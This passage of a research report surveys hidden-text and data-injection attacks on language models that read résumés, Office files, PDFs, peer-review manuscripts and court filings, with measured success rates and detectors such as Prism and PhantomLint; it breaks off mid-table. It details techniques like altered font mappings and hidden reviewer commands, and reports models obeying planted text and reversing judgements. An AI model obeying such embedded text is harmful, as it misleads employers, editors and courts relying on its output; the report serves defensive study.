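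Differences between groups of applicants were mostly small. In the matching product, the detector flagged 1.26% of résumés from people with a master's degree, 1.07% from those with a bachelor's and 0.56% from those with a PhD, though the PhD figure represents only seven people. Technology accounted for the most flagged résumés because it had the most applicants, and its rate was close to average. Zhang and colleagues warn employers not to use these figures to prejudge anyone.

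### Intent, truth and effect

The study calls the flagged résumés "malicious", but the researchers inferred intent from the text being hidden and relevant to hiring. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that they do not attribute malicious intent to the applicants, some of whom may have used templates that already contained hidden text. Both detectors identify the hidden passage, so an employer could delete it and assess the rest of the résumé.

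The study also did not check whether the hidden claims were false. A programmer who knows Java might hide the word in white text after watching one of the online videos that recommend it. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes the study's data injections as fabricated skills and fictitious work histories, but the study did not establish that.

Visible lies are outside the count as well. Barach excludes them from the ResumeShield benchmark as a problem of truthfulness, not injection. In that benchmark's 104 synthetic documents, a human reviewer could have seen every planted text that escaped detection. Barach concludes that attackers must choose between being caught by software and being caught by a person. This is true of commands, which look odd in a résumé. But a false skill in ordinary black type looks like any other skill, so better detection of hidden text could lead some applicants to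 make the same claim openly, though an interview or a reference might then expose it.

The study also does not measure any effect on screening outcomes. The résumés came without records of employers' decisions, and the researchers did not try attacks on working systems, to avoid harming applicants. Neil Gong, another of the researchers, told Kingery that such attacks would have been completely effective a few years ago, but the study did not test this. At hireEZ, people make the final screening decisions.

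In the ranking experiments from *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, planted text helped most when few applicants used it. At a prevalence of 1%, a pool of 100 applicants would contain about one altered résumé. How much that applicant gained in practice would depend on the employer's software and on whether a recruiter compared the extracted skills with the visible text.

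The 1% figure also depends on what the cascade detector can find. Its four rules detect text that is invisible or barely visible, so they would not flag a file that displays one number in normal black type and passes a different one to the parser.

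## Office and PDF files that software reads differently from people

A spreadsheet can show people one number and give software another without containing any hidden text. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, gives the example of a budget with a total stored as 1,000,000. The cell's number format makes Excel divide the value by a thousand for display, a common way to present figures in thousands, so anyone who opens the file sees $1,000. Markitdown, a widely used Microsoft parser, ignores the format and passes on 1,000,000. A manager could approve a budget of $1,000 while the extraction model records 1,000,000.

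The file is valid and contains no command, so malware scanners and prompt-injection detectors have nothing to find.

### Three decisions a parser makes

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives of linked parts written in XML, a markup language similar to HTML. The format, Office Open XML, keeps content separate from the rules for displaying it, and its specification is more than 5,000 pages long. Li describes three decisions that a parser makes when it turns such a file into text.

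- **Selection** determines which parts the parser reads and what it treats as visible. A parser that reads only the main body of a Word document misses the footer, while one that reads everything also picks up passages that Word does not display.
- **Interpretation** determines whether the parser applies display rules, such as the number format in the budget.
- **Serialisation** puts text that the page arranges in two dimensions into a single sequence. PowerPoint stores text boxes with coordinates, and the specification gives them no reading order, so each parser has to choose one.

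Li defines extraction divergence as any difference between the text a parser produces from a file and what an Office application shows by default. The default view of the same file can differ between Microsoft Office and LibreOffice. It also excludes speaker notes and image descriptions, so some of the content that Li counts as unseen is easy to find by opening the right panel.

### Ten parsers compared

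Li tested ten open-source parsers by planting a unique string in each place where a file can hold text, then searching the parser's output for it. Li found these places with a program that analysed the parsers' source code. An ordinary code search would have missed most of them. In one PowerPoint library, such a search found two types of XML element that the library could read, while Li's program found 179, because the library declares the element names separately from the code that uses them.

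In 31 places, at least one parser's output differed from the human view.

| Format | Unseen content passed on | Visible content dropped |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 |
| Word | 4 | 8 |
| Excel | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 12 |

Every parser's output differed in some way from what a reader sees. Markitdown extracted nine kinds of PowerPoint content that readers don't see, including hidden slides and text placed outside the slide. In Word files, the parsers python-docx and unstructured each dropped six kinds of visible content, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. A supplier could therefore put a liability limit in a contract's header or footer, where it would appear on every page but be missing from the extracted record.

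The parsers also changed content that they passed on. Six of the seven spreadsheet parsers returned 1,000,000 for the budget, and only Apache Tika returned $1,000. To test reading order, Li made a slide with boxes A and B above boxes C and D, and raised the right-hand boxes slightly. One parser, Docling, returned A B C D. Two returned B A D C because they sorted the boxes strictly by height, and two returned C A D B, the order the file stores them in. In Word files, all six parsers joined a word that was stored in two pieces. This is normally correct, since Word often splits words during editing, but it also lets a hidden piece change a visible word.

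Li then counted how often these features occur in 2,229 files from public collections, largely government documents.

| Format | Feature | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Footer | 56% |
| Word | Footnote | 13% |
| Word | Hidden text | 7% |
| PowerPoint | Speaker notes | 71% |
| PowerPoint | Text outside the slide | 5% |
| Excel | Number format that materially changes a value | 7% |
| Excel | Hidden sheet | 6% |
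| Excel | Hidden row | 5% |

A detector that flagged every file with one of these features would mostly flag legitimate ones. The 7% figure for number formats also means that an organisation can record wrong amounts from spreadsheets nobody has tampered with.

### Five altered documents

Li built five documents to see whether these differences mislead complete systems:

- **Hidden claim:** a compliance report contains a false security certification in text that Word does not display.
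- **Missing footer:** a pump manual gives the maximum safe pressure only in the footer.
- **Number format:** a file displays a total of $1,000 and stores 1,000,000.
- **Reading order:** a slide says that a contractor indemnifies a client, but many parsers return the two names the other way round.
- **Altered word:** a hidden prefix turns "authorized" into "unauthorized".

Li gave each document ten times to four chat assistants and four coding agents, which can choose their own tools for opening a file. An attack counted as a success if the response contained the false reading and didn't mention a discrepancy. The table gives successes out of ten for the systems as of October 2026.

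| System | Hidden claim | Missing footer | Number format | Reading order | Altered word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI (agent) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Codex (agent) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Code (agent) | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
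| Antigravity (agent) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attacks succeeded in 75% of trials on the chat assistants and 54% on the agents. The agents' tool-use records help explain why their results differed. GitHub's and OpenAI's agents relied on standard parsers, while Claude Code and Google's Antigravity usually unpacked the archive and inspected its parts. Antigravity resisted the number-format attack because it checked how Excel would display the cell, but it fell for the attack in the manual because it never opened the footer.

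Li concludes that a system's vulnerability depends more on how it reads files than on its model, noting that Claude failed in 80% of trials as a chat assistant and 24% as a coding agent. The comparison is imperfect because the chat assistants were asked only to summarise the file, while the agents received a request suited to each document. A summary can also omit a pressure limit simply because it is short. Li used few documents for each scenario, so the percentages are more reliable for these files than for the attacks in general.

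Counting a response as safe when it mentions the discrepancy suits a chat assistant, whose user will read the warning, but an extraction system may have nowhere to put one. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex a PDF algebra quiz with five printed problems and a sixth that existed only in the text a parser would read. Both assistants noticed that the sixth problem was not on the printed page, and both solved it anyway. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version of the quiz, but the result illustrates a risk for structured records. If a schema had fields only for answers, the record would include the sixth answer without the remark that its problem was not on the printed page.

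### The same models with different text

To isolate the parser's effect, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text and a neutral question, such as what total was due. The text came either from markitdown's output for the altered file or from a clean file with the same visible content. Li left out the reading-order scenario because its result depends on which parser a system uses. In each of the other four scenarios, each model answered ten times per condition. All 120 answers based on the altered files were wrong, and all 120 based on the clean files were right.

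No model flagged the inflated total. Claude Opus 5.5 compared it with the sum of the individual charges, but the two matched because the parser had passed on the stored values of those charges too. A source check would also accept the total, because it would search the same text.

A better model can still help if it is allowed to examine the rendered page. Li also tested Notion, a document application that lets users choose among several models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were wrong in all 50 trials, GLM-5.3 in 40, and Grok 4.6 in none. All four started with the parser's text, but Grok also had a vision model examine the rendered document. GLM did this only for the manual with the footer, the one scenario in which it resisted the attack.

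### Rebuilding what a person would see

Prism, the defence that Li proposes, is a form of input sanitisation. It rebuilds the visible content of an Office file and gives the model that text instead of an ordinary parser's output. Most of the work follows directly from the specification:

C(f) = serialise(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

C(f) is the text rebuilt from the file f. The innermost function, "atoms", collects every piece of content in f. Then "visible" removes what the default view hides, "display" applies rules such as number formats, "order" arranges the pieces as far as the specification allows, and "serialise" joins them into text.

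Some of these steps depend on context. Prism removes white text on a white page but keeps white text on a coloured one. It includes a footer only if the document's body refers to it, because Word does not print unreferenced footers. It calculates the budget's displayed value from the number format.

The specification does not define where some elements appear on a page. Li describes a Word file with the sentence "the contract is valid" and a floating text box that contains the word "not". The box may or may not appear in the middle of the sentence, depending on the program that opens the file. Prism renders such pages in both LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look, and a vision model transcribes each image. Prism uses the text order from the transcriptions if they agree and marks the passage as ambiguous if they differ.

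Prism restored the visible content of all five test documents. It did the same for 28 more files with varied values, wording and hiding places. Each of these files had misled all three models when they read markitdown's text, but with Prism's text all 84 answers were correct. Of 26 slide layouts, 14 had only one sensible order, and Prism recovered it for all 14, including eight attacks. These results are strong, but Li designed both the attacks and the defence, and the additional files reuse the same mechanisms.

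The part that works from the specification takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown. Rendering and transcribing the pages takes about 12 seconds. In Li's sample of public files, 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents contained text boxes or drawings that might need this second step, so Word documents would take about 2.5 seconds on average. Almost every presentation would need the second step.

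An organisation that cannot replace its parser can use Prism to check the parser's output. In this mode Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%, and several of the flagged files contained a real divergence. The files came from a collection for testing Office software, and Prism flagged none of the 56 spreadsheets. The rate would probably be higher elsewhere, since 7% of the spreadsheets in Li's larger sample had a number format that materially changed a value.

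Prism's rules do not yet cover text in Excel charts, printed spreadsheet headers or most PowerPoint content. To avoid flagging ordinary slides, the checking mode ignores changes in the order of whole lines, so it can miss a reading-order attack that moves them. In a separate test, extremely small text got past both the rules and a version of the rendering step that read text from a PDF instead of an image. Li has not tested whether reading the image would catch it. Visible text might also influence the vision model that transcribes the pages, a risk Li leaves to future work.

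### Reading pictures of pages

A simpler defence is to give the extraction model an image of every page. Li estimates that parsing text costs about a hundredth as much as rendering a document and reading the images, but this ratio seems to come from processing time, and the difference in price can be much smaller. In the 2024 study of personal web pages, reading a field from an image cost about 1.4 times as much as reading it from text. Those pages were short, however, and each page of a longer document adds another image.

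Images also introduce errors. One of Prism's two drawing programs misreads the budget's number format, so a model that relied on that program's image would have recorded the wrong total. Vision models can misread the page too, as GPT-4 did with many of the phone numbers in the study of personal pages.

A service may also stop using images when a document gets long. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, tested 25 kinds of extraction divergence in PDFs. None misled Gemini's web chat when the altered page was alone or at the end of a 40-page or 80-page document, but 21 did when it was at the end of a 120-page document. Liu and Ming infer that Gemini switches from images to parsed text somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, perhaps to save money. Users see no sign of the switch, so a company that tested Gemini on short invoices could wrongly assume that its long contracts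 were safe.

### PDFs with two sets of characters

In a PDF, the font determines which shape each character code draws, and a separate table maps the code to a letter or digit for software that extracts the text. Normally the two match. Without adding any text, the joiner from the invoice example could alter the table so that software reads the 4 in €4,180 as a 6. Accessibility features allow something similar, because a PDF can attach replacement text to a passage for software to read instead.

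Liu and Ming sorted their 25 cases by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Effect on the parsed text |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | The file declares different characters from those on the page |
| Hidden text | 11 | Text appears that the page does not show |
| Reading order | 3 | Visible text appears in a different sequence |
| Incomplete font data | 8 | The parser guesses the characters and gets them wrong |

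In tests of 16 PDF tools, each case worked on at least one. Ten of the tools can both render pages and extract text. Adobe Acrobat was the most consistent of these ten, but its extracted text still differed from its rendering in nine cases. PDFium's differed in 22.

Liu and Ming found similar results with seven commercial language model services. They planted false claims and answers, with no commands, in documents and asked the services to summarise each document or answer a question about it. The planted text misled each service in between 12 and 21 of the 25 cases. A case counted if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, but most of the successful cases worked at least eight times. In 1,260 runs on unaltered versions of the documents, no service returned the planted claim or answer.

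The service used to reach a model affected how many cases it was exposed to. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 cases through OpenAI's service and 17 through Microsoft's Azure, while three Anthropic models of different sizes were exposed to the same 15. Because Liu and Ming kept the questions the same, this is better evidence that exposure depends on file handling than Li's comparison of chat assistants and agents. Running a model locally did not remove the problem, since the desktop applications Ollama and LM Studio passed altered content to the model in 16 and 17 cases respectively.

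### Altered fonts and zero-size text

Attackers can use the same features to conceal commands. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) modified fonts so that a command looked like harmless text on the page. Fonts in the common TrueType format map a character's code to a shape by adding an offset to the code. Changing the offset changes the shape that people see but not the code that software reads. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* used this technique to make commands to AI reviewers look like copyright notices.

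Xiong and colleagues planted commands to insert either a company slogan or a political view into the model's answer.

| Planted content | PDF | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Company slogan | 70% | 47% |
| Political view | 63% | 20% |

A single copy of the command succeeded about 10% of the time, and repeating it raised the rate to as much as 50% in that part of the study. None of 60 antivirus programs flagged the fonts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models would respond to the commands. GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable than two Claude 3 models, and the researchers suggest that greater language ability may increase the risk. The difference could also come from how the companies handle files, which greatly affected Liu and Ming's results.

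Hiding text by setting its size to zero doesn't require an altered font. *TRAPDOC* (Jin, Sung and colleagues, 2025) places false words at font size zero between pieces of visible text, to mislead people who give homework or sensitive documents to a language model without reading them properly. According to Promptfoo's catalogue entry *Phantom Token User Deception*, the method worked on GPT and Claude systems that read a PDF's text but had no effect on systems that read page images.

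Some services have since begun to filter text like this. In Liu and Ming's tests, text of near-zero size got through all ten tools that both draw pages and extract text, and it reached GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 of the 25 cases, and GPT-5.5 to 18. The three cases that stopped working all relied on text that was tiny, flattened or outside the page, while replaced characters still got through.

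### What hidden-text filters miss

OpenDataLoader, a parser advertised as filtering hidden prompts, removed three of the 11 kinds of hidden text in Liu and Ming's tests. The Kimi K2.6 service usually removed whole hidden paragraphs but often missed a few hidden characters on the same line as a visible answer. This matters more for extraction than for summaries, because a few extra characters can change an invoice number or an amount.

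Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for suspicious structures in the PDF. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per document, compared with over 20 seconds for drawing the pages and reading them with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images into text. The scanner detected all 25 cases, but its rules were written to catch those files. It also gave a high-confidence warning about fonts for 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. Liu and Ming checked 30 of these warnings, and all concerned harmless fonts, mostly from the typesetting system TeX. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files to examine further, rather than to reject files.

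Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, compares the text with the page, much as the slower of the two résumé detectors did, but limits the comparison to passages that resemble a command. The program first measures how close each passage is in meaning to ten typical phrases, such as a request for a positive review. It then draws the part of the page where a suspicious passage should appear and runs OCR on it. If S is the set of suspicious passages and Δ is the text missing from the image, the program reports

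S ∩ Δ

which is the text that belongs to both. A visible command is therefore not reported, and neither is hidden text that does not resemble a command.

PhantomLint detected the hidden command in all 26 of Murray's synthetic files and all 113 real ones, including 65 CVs. It correctly did not flag six real documents whose commands were visible. Murray found most of the 113 real files by searching Google for phrases much like those on PhantomLint's list, which makes the perfect result on them less impressive. Commands in unusual wording would have been harder both to find this way and to detect.

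Murray also ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers from a machine learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, a false alarm rate of 0.09%. Each paper took about 68 seconds on a laptop. OCR can read some near-white text that people cannot see, so PhantomLint blurs faint areas before running OCR. A vision model given page images could also read such text.

PhantomLint is poorly suited to résumés like those that hireEZ received, because hidden skills do not resemble commands and its first step would rarely pass them on to OCR. Running OCR on every passage would cover them, but it would take longer and produce more false alarms.

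### A benchmark with harmless twins

A detector can score well on synthetic files by recognising traces of the program that made them. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to expose this. The benchmark has 29,322 one-page PDFs, of which 9,774 contain a hidden command. Altered files have harmless counterparts made from the same original document. Some of these counterparts, called confounders, are meant to stop a detector from relying on such traces. The researchers keep all versions of a document together when they divide the files into training and test sets.

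The main detector combines features of the PDF, such as text position and font size, with the extracted text, after removing known markers left by the generator. The test set had 973 altered files and 1,946 harmless ones.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PDF features and text | 0.960 |
| PDF features only, best model | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| PromptGuard, text only | 0.390 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R into one score, 2PR/(P + R). The main detector caught 971 altered files, missed two and wrongly flagged 78 harmless ones, so its precision was 92.6% and its recall 99.8%. PromptGuard's recall was 25.2%, compared with 5% on hireEZ's résumés, which contained few hidden commands.

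Another text-only model scored perfectly, the best result in the study. The researchers do not count this score as evidence because they found that the model relied partly on words left by the generator.

Almost all of the main detector's 78 false alarms came from the confounders. It was right on 95.9% of the 973 altered files and their 973 matched confounders, which implies about 80 errors. Two were missed attacks, so the detector must have wrongly flagged about 8% of the confounders. An organisation would therefore get more false alarms if more of its harmless files resembled the confounders. If 1% of incoming files carried an attack and the detector wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, as it did across all the harmless test files, only about a fifth of its warnings would be correct.

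The detector also performed poorly on some kinds of attack absent from its training data. When the first letters of other text spelled out a command, the detector scored the altered file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42.4% of pairs, worse than guessing. The benchmark does not include real documents, scans or attackers who adapt to the detector, and the researchers make no claim about the detector's performance on any of these.

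### False statements in plain sight

All these methods depend on a difference between what the page shows and the text that software extracts. If the joiner prints €6,180 in ordinary black type, there is no difference. Prism would correctly return €6,180, as would a model that read an image of the page, and PhantomLint and the CrackedPDFs detector would find no hidden command. These methods would also fail to expose an invented job printed on a résumé, or an invoice that describes new doors as a repair.

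Sanitisation can still make such lies riskier, because anyone who reads the page can see them. A clerk at the housing association might remember that the agreed price was €4,180 and notice a higher one on the page, but would never have seen a false value in the file's character table. If the association pays the invoice automatically, no clerk sees it, so the joiner could print the higher price and would have no reason to tamper with the file.

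## Hidden instructions in papers sent for peer review

Some scientists have hidden instructions in their papers for language models that peer reviewers might use. In peer review, a journal or conference sends an unpublished paper to a few experts, who assess it and recommend whether to accept it. Many venues forbid these reviewers from giving the paper to a language model, partly to keep it confidential. Under such a ban, the hidden instructions can influence only a reviewer who breaks the rules, and some authors have defended the practice on those grounds.

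### The preprints of July 2025

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that preprints (papers posted online before formal review) from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions for AI tools to give good reviews. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* says Nikkei found 17 such papers, all on the server arXiv. Most were in computer science, and their authors had hidden the instructions in white or extremely small type, as job applicants do.

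In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched on 7 July for phrases typical of hidden prompts, found 18 papers containing them, and sorted the papers into four types.

| Type | Papers | What the hidden text asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | A favourable review, in two papers with no negatives mentioned |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept, with praise for impact, rigour and novelty |
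| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | A review built from listed strengths and a few trivial weaknesses |

Seven of the ten requests for a positive review had identical wording. Lin takes such repetition as a sign that authors copied the text from one another instead of designing their own attacks. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea to a November 2024 Twitter post and a paper by Rui Ye and colleagues from the following month, both of which aimed to expose the weakness.

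Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers. He calls his count a lower bound because a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar ones, and an author can plant text in the copy sent for review but leave it out of the public one.

### Steering a judgement

The housing association can check a false invoice total against the purchase order, but an editor has no document that gives the correct score for a paper. Models also disagree about unaltered papers. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, asked four models to accept or reject 180 medical papers. All four agreed on only 66% of them. All but one pair of models scored below 0.1 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An editor therefore has little reason to distrust one model's review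 just because a second model disagrees with it.

A source check would not help much either. The detailed outlines Lin found tell the model which strengths to praise and which small faults to mention, such as figure formatting. A review that followed such an outline could cite a real passage for every statement and still mislead the editor by omitting the serious faults.

Language models tend to review papers generously, so the effect of a hidden command has to be judged against the reviews they give without one. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews* (2025) found that simple planted commands raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models accepted over 95% of papers without them. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a command like those in the preprints and could not show that it had any effect. The model gave the paper a very high rating without the command, and still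 listed negatives when the command was present. In Lin's own test, hidden text did not change the output when the user explicitly asked for criticism. The researchers who risked their reputations by hiding text in the 18 preprints may have gained very little from it.

### Five kinds of planted text in 100 papers

In the preprint *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) hid instructions aimed at AI reviewers in 100 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine learning conferences. All the papers were published before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The researchers uploaded the files to ChatGPT and Gemini through the ordinary web pages, as a reviewer would. In 5,600 runs, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%.

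Two types of hidden instruction served an attacker by asking for an enthusiastic or a harsh review. The other three could serve a conference organiser. One told the model to refuse to write a review, one told it to include a recognisable phrase, and one sent the user to a website that could log the visit. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, Torrielli's (2025) own summary of the study, gives these success rates for the first four types.

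| Planted text | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic review | 92.9% | 85.6% |
| Harsh review | 52.8% | 79.0% |
| Refusal to review | 80.3% | 89.8% |
| Recognisable phrase | 90.3% | 88.8% |

The top row is the weakest evidence of manipulation, since a model that tends to praise papers would often write an enthusiastic review anyway. The other rows are stronger evidence because a model would rarely refuse or insert a particular phrase without the planted text.

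Hidden text at the beginning of a paper worked better than hidden text at the end, by an average of 13.6 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini. Torrielli suggests that models give early text more weight when working out their task, but a chat service that cut off long files would produce a similar pattern. The researchers also wrote each text in two styles, as an internal note and as formal directives, and both styles worked on both systems.

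A language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. People checked 7.5% of the results, and the model agreed with them 95% of the time. The study also measured tone, scoring the words of each review from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). This measure is less informative because it barely separates accepted papers, whose human reviews averaged 0.827, from rejected ones, whose reviews averaged 0.816. It therefore cannot show how much a recommendation changed, although Gemini's harsh reviews, at −0.007, were clearly different from typical human reviews.

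### Higher scores and missed flaws

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, compared AI reviews of a urology paper with and without hidden text. They made four versions of the paper, one sound and three with deliberate flaws in the methods, results or discussion, and had three small models review each version 30 times per condition. The hidden text was one sentence that praised the article and recommended accepting it without revision.

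| Model | Score without hidden text (1 to 5) | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 | 4.85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 | 4.99 |

The share of reviews recommending acceptance rose from none to nearly all. Choi and colleagues call the sentence an instruction, but it is closer to data injection because it contains no command and reads like another reviewer's opinion.

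The share of reviews that found every flaw in the methods section also fell, from 56.3% to 25.6%, even though the hidden sentence did not mention flaws. With the hidden text present, Gemini and Claude recommended acceptance every time, even when asked for strict criticism. GPT-4o mini almost never recommended acceptance when asked to be strict, but it requested only minor revisions on every manuscript and gave higher scores than it did without the hidden text.

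Tomazini and colleagues tested whether hidden text could reverse a model's recommendation. They recorded each model's first recommendation, added an instruction in white text to give the opposite one, and asked the model again. They then asked a third time, telling the model to ignore and report any recommendation inside the manuscript.

| Model | Reversed | Reversed despite the warning | Planted text noticed, with the warning |
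|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

DeepSeek detected the planted text in most manuscripts but reversed its recommendation in nearly all of them. Sending a paper to a person whenever the model reported planted text would have stopped many more of these attacks than relying on its revised recommendation.

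The study concludes that the warning made no meaningful difference, since reversals fell only from 84.4% to 76.8% overall. But the models had accepted most papers at first, so 643 of the 720 tests used an instruction to reject the paper. In the other 77, which used an instruction to accept it, as a real author would, reversals fell from 58 (75%) to 31 (40%). The warning probably helped more against dishonest authors than it did overall, but the sample is small, and some reversals may be due to chance because each model read each manuscript only once per condition.

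All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5.4 did in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. However, Gros and Gleave often misled GPT-5.4 with text refined over several rounds.

### Traps that favour the author

According to The Decoder (2025), a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the hidden text unacceptable and announced that one paper would be withdrawn. Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI. On this view, the text is a honeypot that does no harm to anyone who follows the rules.

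Lin replies that a real honeypot would not benefit the person who sets it. It could be an instruction to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without raising the author's score. All 18 texts were requests for favourable treatment. They would also have made poor traps, because an author who receives a positive review cannot tell whether the text caused it.

*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025; reposted by Philosophy News) includes a partial defence from an author who had planted such text. In hindsight, the author would have chosen an alternative less likely to get the paper rejected, but worried that a reviewer who noticed the alternative could easily avoid it. That is a reason to make a trap subtle, and the made-up citation the post suggests would be subtle without asking for praise.

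Lin classes hidden requests for praise as a questionable research practice, a category below misconduct, because the concealment and the benefit to the author are visible but the intent is not. *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers* (Nair, 2026) reports that ICML, another large machine learning conference, judges the practice more harshly and compares it to bribing a reviewer. Under this comparison, self-defence does not excuse the practice, because offering a bribe is wrong even if the rules forbid the reviewer to take it.

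Gans (2025), in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, uses an economic model to argue that hidden text can do some good. When the risk of getting caught is moderate, only people with weak papers plant text. A reviewer who finds it can then infer something about the paper's quality, and reviewers do some of the reading themselves instead of always using AI. The benefit exists only while AI reviews are cheap and inaccurate. Once they are reasonably accurate, strong detection of planted text works better.

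### Traps set by the organisers

Conference organisers can hide text in papers that makes an AI-written review recognisable without changing its verdict. Lin proposed asking the model to replace certain Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, which a simple search would find in the submitted review. When Torrielli and colleagues tested a phrase of this kind, it appeared in about nine out of ten reviews.

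ICML used hidden text in all papers submitted to its 2026 conference. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers connected with those papers had broken the rules on language models. These were "reciprocal reviewers", who review other people's papers in connection with submitting their own. One version of the announcement gives their number as 398 and another as 506. Nihar Shah, who led the effort, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

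NeurIPS did the same for its 2026 conference, with text instructing models to use telltale phrases in their reviews. The phrases The Transmitter quotes are ordinary English, so a person could write one by chance. Suppose a phrase occurs in one human-written review in 1,000, and models wrote 100 of 10,000 reviews. If 90% of those 100 contain the phrase, the organisers flag 90 reviews correctly and about ten wrongly, so about one accusation in ten is false. Requiring two unrelated, equally rare phrases would nearly eliminate chance matches, but it would catch only 81% of model-written reviews if models included each phrase independently 90% of the time. Disguised Cyrillic letters avoid this trade-off, because people almost never type them in an English word by accident.

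Hidden instructions meant to catch reviewers who use a language model will miss those who rewrite its output in their own words or give it a copy without the hidden text. Tools that find hidden text in PDFs would help reviewers remove it. Converting the file can also reveal the instructions. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing eight papers for NeurIPS, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, and some of the planted text became visible in the converted files.

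Auer first assumed that the authors had planted the hidden text and rejected the paper. He withdrew the flag after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a discussion online. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same text in all four of her assigned papers and in the conference's copy of her own. The NeurIPS committee says it replies to reviewers who notice the text and tells them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who rejects a paper without asking would not get that reply. Auer also objects that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on.

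Torrielli argues that this defence and the attack either both work or both fail, because a model that inserts an organiser's phrase will also obey an author's request for praise. But a model could come to refuse requests for praise and still include a harmless phrase, just as GPT-5 answered many harmless planted questions but rarely obeyed harmful commands. If developers succeed in making models ignore all instructions in documents, the organisers' trap will stop working along with the attack.

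### What conferences and publishers forbid

Rules for authors have become stricter. ICLR's 2026 rules forbid manipulative injections, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews*. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, people who violate the conference's standards can face sanctions and have their papers rejected, and ICML may give their names to other conferences and journals. ICML still allows hidden text meant only to detect AI use, according to Philosophy News.

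Conferences and journals differ on whether reviewers may use language models. NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers not to share submissions with any language model. Its 2026 policy allows chatbots for background research but forbids uploading papers. ICLR allows reviewers to use models in 2026 if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output. Lin found in July 2025 that Elsevier and Cell Press prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley permitted limited use with disclosure. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited it, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance.

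Bans have not stopped reviewers from using language models. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews submitted to ICLR in 2024, and those reviews tended to have higher scores.

For its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every paper an official AI review alongside the human ones. The AI review contained a synopsis, a check of the literature and a technical critique, but no score for planted text to raise, though such text could still soften the critique. An official system also lets the organisers sanitise every file before the model reads it, whereas a reviewer who secretly uploads a PDF to a chatbot depends on how that service processes the file.

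## Hidden instructions in court filings

The people who receive a court filing may give it to a language model, and its author may want to influence what the model writes, as with a paper under review. Courts have more power over authors than conferences do, and in 2026 judges in Brazil and the United States punished people who had hidden commands to AI systems in their filings. A few months earlier, security researchers had shown that hidden text in a lawyer's research material could lead to a stolen password.

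A briefing on Mondaq by the law firm Jones Walker compares the three incidents by whether anything screened the document before a model read it and by what the model's output could do.

| | Labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil | Superior Court, Connecticut | Vincent, a legal research assistant |
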